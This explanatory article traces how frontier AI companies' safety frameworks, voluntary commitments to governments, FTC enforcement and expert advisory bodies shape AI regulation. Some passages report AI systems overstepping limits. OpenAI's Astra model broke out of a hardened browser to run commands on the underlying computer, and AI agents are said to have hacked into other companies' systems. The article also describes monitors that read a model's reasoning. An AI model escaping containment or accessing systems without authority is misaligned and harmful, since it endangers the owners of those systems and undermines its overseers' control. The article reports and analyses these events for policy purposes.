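# How corporate AI policies and government regulation shape each other

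## What it means for company policies and government rules to converge

The companies that train the most capable AI models publish policies on how they test their models for dangers and what they do when they find one. Governments pass laws and issue codes on the same dangers. Since 2023, lawmakers have written company practices into statute, and companies have revised their policies with the law in mind. Convergence means that company policies and government rules are becoming more similar. The word covers several kinds of change, and a claim about one kind may not be true of the others.

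### The actors

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These models can write, program and increasingly carry out long computer tasks on their own. Legislatures set duties for these companies, and agencies interpret the duties, investigate and impose fines. In the European Union, one law covers all member states. In the United States, the states have done most of the legislating, and Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described them in December 2026 as acting without a comprehensive federal law.

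Other actors contribute knowledge more than authority. Government AI institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, employ technical staff who examine models, often before release and with the developer's agreement. Outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, do similar work. Governments also appoint expert advisory bodies. For the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consulted a panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, who gave technical feedback but did not endorse any policy.

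### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a company's published policy on testing its models for severe risks and responding to what it finds. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR compared the frameworks of twelve companies and found nine recurring parts. These include security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), safeguards on the version that customers use, and conditions for halting release and for halting development. Others cover how thoroughly and how often to test, who oversees the process, and how the company may change the policy. All twelve frameworks included safeguards for deployed models, but only eight set conditions for halting development, and only seven committed the company to drawing out a model's full abilities in testing.

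The ninth part is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. Nine of the twelve had this part. Most thresholds concern help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or the automation of AI research. Each is a conditional promise that if a model can do a certain thing, the company will have certain protections in place before going further.

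OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It sets two thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model that reaches "High" must have safeguards in place before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Staff run automated tests, with warning scores set in advance, and collect the results in a Capabilities Report. An internal Safety Advisory Group uses the report to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study by human experts. A Safeguards Report then describes how harm could occur, how well each protection works, and how much risk remains. The group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the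 decision.

OpenAI's model Astra went through this process in the summer of 2026. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls, but continued testing it.

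OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether a model can build attacks from known software flaws. Some of those flaws might have appeared in its training data, so OpenAI assembled 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed the threshold.

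The safeguards addressed both malicious users and the model acting without authority. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, and in tests it refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also added monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop its actions, and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. *Safety overview* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model two days later.

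In this case the threshold changed what the company did, but OpenAI still made every judgement itself. It wrote the threshold, ran the tests and found its own safeguards sufficient. Its framework calls for a halt to development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate protections. OpenAI delayed only parts of the work before announcing, in the same post, the Critical finding and its satisfaction with the protections. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Two weeks before the finding, it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

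### From self-regulation to statute

Safety frameworks began as self-regulation, which is at one end of a range of instruments, with statute at the other. The instruments differ in who writes the rules, who checks that companies follow them, and who can punish companies that do not.

| Instrument | Who writes | Who checks | Who punishes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The company | The company and any outsiders it invites | No outside authority; customers, staff and the press may react | A safety framework that a company adopts unprompted |
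| Voluntary commitment | Companies and a government together | The companies, sometimes with auditors they hire | No authority, though a broken promise costs reputation | The White House accord of September 2026 |
| Co-regulation | Companies, with experts or officials, under public authority | An industry body or a public agency | The industry body under a public supervisor, or the agency itself | The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI |
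| Statute | The legislature | An agency or public prosecutor | An agency or court | California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) |

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, offers a test of accountability that applies to every row. Outsiders must be able to observe the company's conduct, and a competent body must be able to demand reasons for it and impose consequences. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's regime for AI medical devices as strong on accountability because the agency reviews devices before sale and can recall them afterwards. Of the six arrangements compared, Rost rates the voluntary commitments of frontier developers as the weakest in institutional design, although they are the ones that operate for the most capable systems. Rost warns that another analyst could score borderline cases differently. The test still gives a fairly clear result for the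 Astra decision, because OpenAI published a good deal of information but its framework gives no outside body the power to demand reasons or overrule the company.

In practice, the table's rows overlap. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can, over time, shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them. A company may also write a safety framework unprompted, promise a government that it will keep one, and later find that a code or statute requires it. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds it uses, but the company still chooses those thresholds. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that members of both parties in Congress support bills that would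 make such frameworks compulsory nationwide. However, Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

### Three senses of convergence

Company policies and government rules can converge in text, in practice, or in the level of risk that each side accepts.

Convergence in text means that the documents use the same concepts and make similar demands, which anyone with the documents can check. For instance, signatories of the EU Code promise to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, and these closely resemble the thresholds already in company frameworks. Convergence in practice means that people run comparable tests at comparable moments and respond to the results in comparable ways. Outsiders can establish this only with access to the company, or at least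 honest reports from inside. Convergence in accepted risk means that both sides would stop at the same level of risk. This is by far the hardest to observe, because hardly anyone states that level as a number. OpenAI's standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a phrase that two reasonable people could read very differently.

A company policy and a government rule can converge in wording and testing method but still differ in how much risk they accept. In a hypothetical case, a company called Alder and a country called Norland use the same sentence to prohibit releasing a model that gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon until safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Both hire the same team to try to get past the safeguards, and the team succeeds in one attempt out of 1,000. Alder releases the model because it accepts any rate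 below one in 500. Norland's regulator would forbid the release because it accepts nothing above one in 50,000. If 5,000 people a year made a serious attempt, Alder's limit would allow ten successes a year, while Norland's would allow one in a decade.

The accepted level of risk can also change without any change to a policy's text. Under its framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Similar wording is therefore the least informative evidence of convergence on safety, although it is the easiest to collect.

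Convergence is easy to confuse with compliance, coordination among companies and regulatory capture. Compliance means that a company obeys a rule, which it can do for years while rejecting the law's approach. It also runs only from government to company, whereas convergence includes a government copying a company's policy. Coordination brings companies' policies closer to each other, through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum or because companies read each other's documents, and can happen without any legislature acting. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the interests of the regulated companies. Capture can cause convergence, but so can an honest conclusion on both sides that a certain test works. The resulting texts might be identical, so telling the two causes apart requires knowing who proposed the wording, what the alternatives were and who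 gained from the choice.

### Why organisations grow alike

Sociologists had a theory of this kind of resemblance long before AI companies existed. The classic version is DiMaggio and Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983). Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* traces the idea partly to something Powell kept seeing, which was colourfully dressed students going into the bathrooms before job interviews and coming out in muted business clothes. He and DiMaggio argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main cause of bureaucratic sameness, and they described three pressures that produce it.

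By DiMaggio and Powell's definition, coercion "stems from political influence and the problem of legitimacy". SB 53 is an example in AI because it requires the large developers it covers to publish a safety framework.

Shared professional norms come from people who have similar training, read the same work and agree on what competent practice looks like. Reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commented on the *International AI Safety Report*. Its writers came largely from universities and research institutes, and its secretariat was based partly in the UK's AI Security Institute.

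When nobody knows what works, organisations usually copy a peer that seems to know. In a footnote to its 2025 framework, OpenAI says its adoption of reports on capabilities and safeguards parallels Anthropic's policy. In the next footnote, it says Meta's framework informed its criteria for which dangers to track.

The theory fits the relation between companies and governments only loosely. DiMaggio and Powell wrote about organisations in a common field, and a legislature and an AI developer do very different jobs. Their power to coerce each other is also unequal, because a legislature can compel a company while a company can only lobby, warn or threaten to leave. The pressures are hard to separate in real cases. A developer that copies a rival's reporting system may admire it, or may expect a regulator to require the same thing next year. None of the three pressures depends on the copied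 practice being effective, so resemblance alone is not evidence that the practice works.

### Landmarks, 2023 to December 2026

The White House obtained its first voluntary commitments from AI companies in July 2023. Anthropic published the first safety framework that September, governments met at Bletchley Park in November, and OpenAI published its own framework in December. In May 2024 sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks, and in August the EU's AI Act entered into force. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and the EU Code of Practice was published. California enacted SB 53 that September, and President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) records that the White House proposed a national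 legislative framework in March 2026 and that two members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September. Six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September, and Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by 1 December the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author was rewriting the bill.

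## Voluntary commitments made to governments

A company that promises a government to test its models, guard them against theft or hire an outside auditor takes on costs that no law requires. Between July 2023 and November 2026, the largest AI developers made four sets of such promises, two to the White House and two in international agreements. Economists had already studied similar promises by manufacturers that release toxic chemicals. They disagree about why companies volunteer, and therefore about how much their promises are likely to be worth.

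### Why a company would volunteer

Forestalling is when companies act voluntarily in the hope of making a stricter law less likely. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models it as a contest between firms and the public. In the model, people who want a law have to learn about the problem, organise and lobby, and they will do so only if they expect the law to be worth more to them than the effort and expense. A firm that acts early can give them part of what they want, which leaves them less to gain from a law.

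Suppose a strict pollution law would be worth 50 to the people of a town, and campaigning for it would cost them 20. If the local factory does nothing, they campaign and end up 30 better off. If the factory cleans up enough to give them 35 of the 50, the law would add only 15, which is less than the cost of a campaign. The residents get 35 without campaigning, and the factory avoids the strict law. A dominant firm normally deters rivals by making it less profitable to enter its market, but here the firm deters its opponents by making them better off. Maxwell and colleagues derived conditions under which such a bargain benefits everyone once the cost of influencing policy is included, so forestalling a law this way does not necessarily harm the public.

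A firm will spend no more on keeping a promise than the promise saves it in expected losses from legislation. In a second invented example, a law would cost a firm 100, and the firm puts the chance of its passing at 50%, so the expected loss is 50. If a promise cuts the chance to 20%, the expected loss falls to 20, and the firm will spend up to 30 on keeping the promise. If the chance was only 10% to begin with, the firm will spend at most 10, even on a promise that removes the threat entirely. A government that has ruled out legislation should therefore not expect expensive promises.

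This arithmetic assumes that the firm can estimate how likely the law is and how far its promise changes the odds, and that outsiders can tell whether the firm is keeping its word. If they cannot, the announcement alone lowers the chance of a law, and the firm saves its 30 without keeping its promise. The example also treats the industry as one firm. When a law threatens six companies, each can gain from the others' restraint without restraining itself, which makes a joint promise more attractive than six separate ones.

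Voluntary commitments can also make laws easier to pass, so the assumption that they replace laws is the most doubtful one, at least for AI. Once several companies have shown that a practice is affordable, legislators can require it with less fear of doing damage, and the companies that already follow it have less reason to object.

Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on releases of toxic chemicals. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and found that firms reduced their releases as the threat rose. The proxy is imperfect, because a growing conservation movement can also bring boycotts and lawsuits. Innes and Sam (2008) list several such motives. A firm may volunteer to avoid liability, deter a boycott or persuade inspectors to visit less often. Instead of trying to forestall regulation, it may even hope that its example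 will lead the government to tighten the rules, because stricter rules can hurt its competitors more.

Lyon later looked at the government's reasons as well as the firms'. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, an article for a general audience, described the sudden turn to voluntary environmental protection as "strange, if not downright suspicious". The more technical *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) examined agreements in which a government offers firms good publicity and modest technical help for reaching environmental goals. Earlier papers had treated these agreements as a low-cost way to prevent clumsy regulation. Lyon showed that they may instead be weak tools that a government uses when political opposition makes a tax impossible.

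If companies make promises to forestall a law, those promises should require more of them as the law becomes more likely. If a government instead settles for promises because it cannot or will not legislate, they will require little of the companies.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

The Biden administration obtained the first voluntary commitments in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

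The companies made eight promises. They would run red-teaming exercises, in which staff and outsiders try to make a model cause harm. They would share information about risks with governments and with each other, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models could and could not do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. They intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same matters came into force, so on paper the promises were not a substitute for law.

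The commitments companies signed in July and September covered different models. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company behind the leaders could have signed it without its next model being covered. The September text closed this gap for later signatories by covering any model more powerful than the signing company's own best.

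Very little in the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House was measurable. The White House described the commitments in three pages and did not define what would count as fulfilling them. For example, it did not specify how much red-teaming would be enough. Only the commitment to public reporting called for companies to publish anything, and the White House set up no system for monitoring the others. President Trump later rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, but the companies' commitments remained in place.

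### How far the companies kept the 2023 promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check. It splits the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and scores all 16 companies on them. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, about three quarters. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

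The average score was 53%. No company met every indicator, although OpenAI met 25 of the 30.

| Company | Signed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80.0% |
| Google | July 2023 | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73.3% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 66.7% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 66.7% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53.3% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50.0% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 50.0% |
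| Palantir | September 2023 | 46.7% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43.3% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 40.0% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 36.7% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 36.7% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 36.7% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13.3% |

The study's published figures for Palantir and Scale AI are inconsistent. Both companies score 36.7% in the text but higher in the detailed results. The higher scores, shown here, are the ones that fit the study's averages. Palantir's score for model-weight security also differs, with full marks in the detailed results and zero in the text. The average for that promise across all companies is 23% with full marks for Palantir and 17% with zero, the lowest of the eight promises in both cases.

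Rewards for outsiders who report flaws came next to last, at 34%, and red-teaming averaged 35%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every danger on the White House list, and only they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. The marking of AI-generated content averaged 92%, but half of the companies made no audio or image models, and most of those earned the points by default. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

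Every company reported on its models' capabilities, and Wang and colleagues note that the market rewards this anyway. The early signatories scored 69% on average and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues doubt that the early signatories scored higher because they had more time, since both groups had more than 15 months. They suspect that the first group's way of doing business already suited the commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum were all early signatories. The seventh early signatory, Inflection, scored 36.7%, which suggests that the kind of company mattered more than the signing date, though one company is weak evidence.

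A zero in this study means that the researchers found no published proof that a company kept a promise, but the company may have kept it without saying so. Security is the clearest example, since a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help a thief. The scoring was generous in other respects. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also has no baseline. It can show that OpenAI did 25 of 30 things, but not how many it would have done without promising anything, which is the most important number for judging whether voluntary commitments work.

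Wang and colleagues recount an earlier, more favorable check, in which *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories in 2024 what they had done. Six replied, and the magazine found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and reporting. METR's 2025 comparison of safety frameworks found that weight security, the weakest item, had become a standard part of them. A written security policy is some progress over saying nothing, but it does not prove that the security is good.

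### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The British and South Korean governments, as hosts of the AI summit in Seoul, obtained the second set of voluntary commitments. Sixteen companies signed, including most of the leading American developers as well as xAI, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China. No Chinese developer had signed the White House commitments.

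The central promise of the Seoul text was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below them. In the extreme case, if it could not keep a model below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy it.

The Seoul commitments were easier to check than the White House commitments because companies promised to publish a safety framework by a set date. The twelve frameworks that METR compared in 2025 suggest that this promise led companies to publish them, or at least coincided with their publication, although some of the sixteen signatories were missing from METR's list. A third of the twelve frameworks lacked any condition for halting development, which was the most demanding of the Seoul promises.

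Each company still decided what its framework contained. A company could satisfy the Seoul commitments with a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years. It could also revise its framework, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it withdrew its pledge to pause development.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

The third set came after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into other companies' systems. On 29 September 2026 President Trump met a large group of technology executives and signed a one-page document with six of them. The chief executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI and Anthropic signed for their companies, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his. The document's full name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*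 quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
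2. An internal team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and see that the company fixes what they find.

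The 2023 commitments mostly listed activities, whereas the Accord mostly sets out who checks them. Part of the Accord is fairly easy to verify, because a company either has an outside auditor and a board committee or does not.

The quality of the audit is much harder to establish. According to an analysis for the legal publisher Mondaq, the commitments lack auditor qualifications, standards of independence, testing methods and any duty to publish the results. The company chooses and pays its own auditor. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that the companies have no common testing method, although they agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. A deeper weakness is that the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so a developer willing to accept a large risk could pass an honest audit.

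Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting without signing the accord, as did executives from Palantir and the chipmaker AMD. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir had signed the 2023 commitments.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it created no new regulatory requirement. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished achievement. The Accord leaves room for Amodei's view, stating that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws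 or regulations".

Companies made voluntary commitments partly to forestall legislation, which was a real threat by September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a wave of state laws on transparency plans and incident reporting, an Illinois requirement for safety audits, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that shares many of the Accord's principles. Companies facing these measures had good reason to show that they could govern themselves.

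But the threat came from a different government than the one that collected the promises. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that on the day of the signing the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. This is closer to Lyon's account, in which a voluntary agreement replaces a measure that is politically impossible. The burden on companies also fits that account. Crowell & Moring notes that many developers already had internal safety teams, so the first two layers probably required little change. The outside audit is the most burdensome addition, and it is also where the text gives companies the most discretion.

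The White House followed the Accord with a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. The companies' promise to meet and set standards together may be their most immediate problem. Competitors who agree on how to run their businesses can break antitrust law, and Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs had already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A statute requiring the same safeguards would remove some of this risk, which gives the signatories another reason not to oppose all AI legislation.

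### The Paris call of November 2026

Six governments and ten companies joined the Paris call for AI safety and security. The Canadian technology publication BetaKit lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and names Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere among the companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call remains open to new signatories.

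The companies agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, to give early warning of danger, and to shut systems down when something goes wrong. They also agreed to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and risks, and to follow common technical standards. The promise to shut systems down goes further than anything in the Accord, which requires companies to fix problems but not to switch anything off. Outsiders could check whether a company kept this promise in an emergency if they knew what had happened and the company had said beforehand what would count as going wrong. Without such a definition, a company can always decide that a problem is not yet serious enough to require a shutdown. BetaKit reports that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises.

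Google and Meta accepted the Accord's audits in September but did not join the Paris call. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both, along with the 2023 and Seoul commitments. A government that relies on voluntary commitments can therefore fail to bind some of the industry's largest companies. This matters for safety because a company that has promised to shut down a dangerous system may worry that a rival that made no such promise will keep running one.

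### Enforcing a promise as a deceptive practice

According to Mondaq's analysis, a company that ignores the Accord faces no legal consequence. That is correct in that the Accord contains no penalty, but there may be another way to enforce it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues that public commitments allow the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to punish companies that break them.

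The argument that voluntary commitments can be enforced relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive acts in commerce. A company doesn't have to promise anything about safety, but if it makes a public promise and then acts differently, it has misled customers who relied on its word. The FTC has long used this reasoning against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2014, for example, it charged Snapchat with deceiving users through its voluntary promise that their messages would disappear, when recipients had simple ways to keep them.

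Under its 1983 policy statement, the FTC considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC would have a fairly easy case against a signatory of the Accord that told customers an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had.

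Materiality is harder to show when a company has made its pledge only to a government. The FTC usually presumes that an express claim about a product is material, but a pledge at the White House is not an advertisement. A bank choosing a model for its own systems might well care about the Accord's audits, but someone who uses a chatbot to write emails has probably never heard of them. The case is stronger if the company repeats the pledge in its sales material, so the companies that promote their commitments most are the most exposed to legal action.

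The remedies are also weak for this purpose. A first deception case normally ends in an order not to repeat the conduct, and the company faces large civil penalties only if it then violates that order. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019, for example, was for violating a 2012 privacy order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use its most direct route to federal court to recover consumers' money. Refunds would do little here anyway, because if a poorly supervised model breaks into a hospital's computers, the main victims are the hospital and its patients, who may never have bought anything from the developer.

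The vagueness of the texts may be the greatest obstacle. A court would have to decide whether a company's controls were "robust" or whether it had "empowered" a team. Wang and colleagues used precise indicators and faced no opposing lawyers, yet their two scorers disagreed in about a quarter of cases. Their assessments also differed from some companies' own claims. Meta said it had met its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing that went beyond publication. Both readings are arguable, and a company in court would need only to show that its own was reasonable.

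A company can also change its promise before breaking it. Deception law can hold a company to its current description of itself, but it cannot require the company to keep making the same promise. If a company announces that it will no longer commission audits, customers who buy afterwards can hardly claim that it misled them about audits.

Much depends on whether the FTC chooses to bring a case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of four leaders of the federal task force, in an administration that prefers cooperation to regulation. Crowell & Moring nevertheless reports that the FTC, the Securities and Exchange Commission and state attorneys general are investigating alleged AI harms more aggressively. State attorneys general can sue under their states' consumer protection laws without the FTC's agreement. If any of them wins, other companies will take their public promises more seriously,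 but their lawyers will also have a reason to word future promises more vaguely.

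## Expert advisory bodies

A promise to keep "robust" controls is hard to enforce partly because nobody has settled what counts as robust. Governments often refer questions like this to an expert advisory body, which they appoint to give advice and which has no power to make or enforce rules.

An expert advisory body answers a government's questions. A regulator, by contrast, can investigate and fine companies. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, writes technical specifications through a formal procedure that ends in a vote. A lobby speaks for the members who fund it, whether or not a government has asked. Lobbyists may also help to write an advisory body's answers. The EU's expert group on AI, for example, included DigitalEurope, a trade association for technology companies, and BEUC, which represents consumer organisations. Governments can legally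 ignore advice, so an advisory body has influence only if someone in power wants to use what it writes.

### How advice becomes a rule

The government first chooses an advisory body's members. Company engineers know how developers test their models and what the tests cost, so a panel that includes them tends to use their employers' methods as examples of what is feasible. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees to have a fair balance of viewpoints and to generally hold open meetings, though it allows exemptions.

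Members of an expert advisory body need a shared vocabulary and a list of risks. A lawyer may use "safety" to mean that nobody is injured, while an engineer may use it to mean that a model does what its developer intended. The list matters more, because legislators seldom regulate a risk that their experts left out.

Next, the experts judge the evidence. Outside experts are especially useful here because people suspect that a company's warnings about its own product are meant to advertise the product's power, and that its reassurances are meant to protect sales. Finally, the experts make recommendations. Legislatures and companies can do little with a vague one such as "encourage responsible innovation", but a legislature can turn "make developers publish their safety tests" into a clause almost as it stands, and a company can adopt the practice without waiting for the law.

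A law may resemble earlier expert advice without having been influenced by it. Governments sometimes commission advice after they have made a decision, since a committee's approval makes the decision easier to defend. A reasonable check is to compare the advice with what officials or legislators had proposed beforehand and with the final rule. If a measure was already in the earlier proposal, the experts at most ratified it. If it first appeared in their advice, or was dropped after they declined to support it, they probably had some influence. This comparison does not capture what committee members and officials told each other in private.

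### The EU's High-Level Expert Group

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, led by Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia. Nearly half came from companies and business associations, including Google, IBM and SAP. Most of the rest came from universities and civil society.

The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, with seven requirements for AI systems. It published policy recommendations that June. In July 2020 the group finished a checklist that companies could use to assess their own systems, after more than 350 organisations had tried a draft. Most of the seven requirements have a recognisable counterpart in the AI Act of 2024.

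| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Closest provisions of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems and stop them |
| Technical robustness and safety | High-risk systems must be accurate, robust and secure against attack |
| Privacy and data governance | Rules on the quality of training data; privacy stays mostly with existing data protection law |
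| Transparency | Instructions for organisations that use a system; notice to people who are talking to a machine |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data; some users must assess effects on fundamental rights |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly left to voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Risk management, technical documentation and automatic record-keeping |

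In the memorandum accompanying its April 2021 proposal, the Commission wrote that it had derived the minimum requirements for high-risk systems from the guidelines, and that these requirements were already the state of the art for many diligent operators. The group had also recommended in 2019 that the strictness of regulation depend on the type of risk, and this became the organising principle of the Act.

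The group's advice shaped the text of the law, since there was no earlier draft for it to ratify. But the decision to legislate was political. The group's guidelines were voluntary, and Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, while seeking to become the Commission's president. The group then supplied much of the law's content.

The group's influence also had limits. The Act's final definition of an AI system is closer to one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development than to the group's. More importantly for frontier developers, the EU's legislators added the rules for general-purpose models during negotiations in 2022 and 2023, well after the group had finished. The group did much more to shape the duties for software that screens job applicants than those for OpenAI or Anthropic.

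The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, himself a member of the group, was the best-known critic of its composition. In *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019, he accused the group of "ethics washing", meaning that companies were using a debate about ethics to delay binding law. He counted four ethicists among the 52 members. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. According to Metzinger, other members objected to the phrase, and the published guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead.

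The group had a partial reply to Metzinger, because its guidelines state that they are not meant to replace or deter regulation. Two months after his article, the group recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals, and the AI Act prohibits social scoring. The Act does not prohibit autonomous weapons, because it does not cover military uses. Metzinger was not proud of the compromise, but he thought the guidelines were the best in the world on their subject.

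Industry members could therefore soften the group's text, but they could not veto what the European Parliament later did with it. They may have had more influence on the general approach. All seven requirements concern how to build and run a system responsibly, rather than which systems should not be built at all.

### California's Working Group

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, a broad safety bill for frontier models, and asked a small group of academics and policy experts to help California find a better approach. The group, called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, had three leaders: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

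None of the three worked for a frontier developer, but Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 before the veto. She had also co-founded an AI start-up, World Labs, whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had campaigned against the bill.

The group published a draft in March 2025, invited comments, and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that June. The report argued that lawmakers need not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and pointed to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, where companies had known more about the dangers than the public did. It mainly recommended transparency. The state would have better evidence for any stricter rules if developers had to disclose their practices and report accidents, and if insiders and outside researchers could speak without fear of retaliation.

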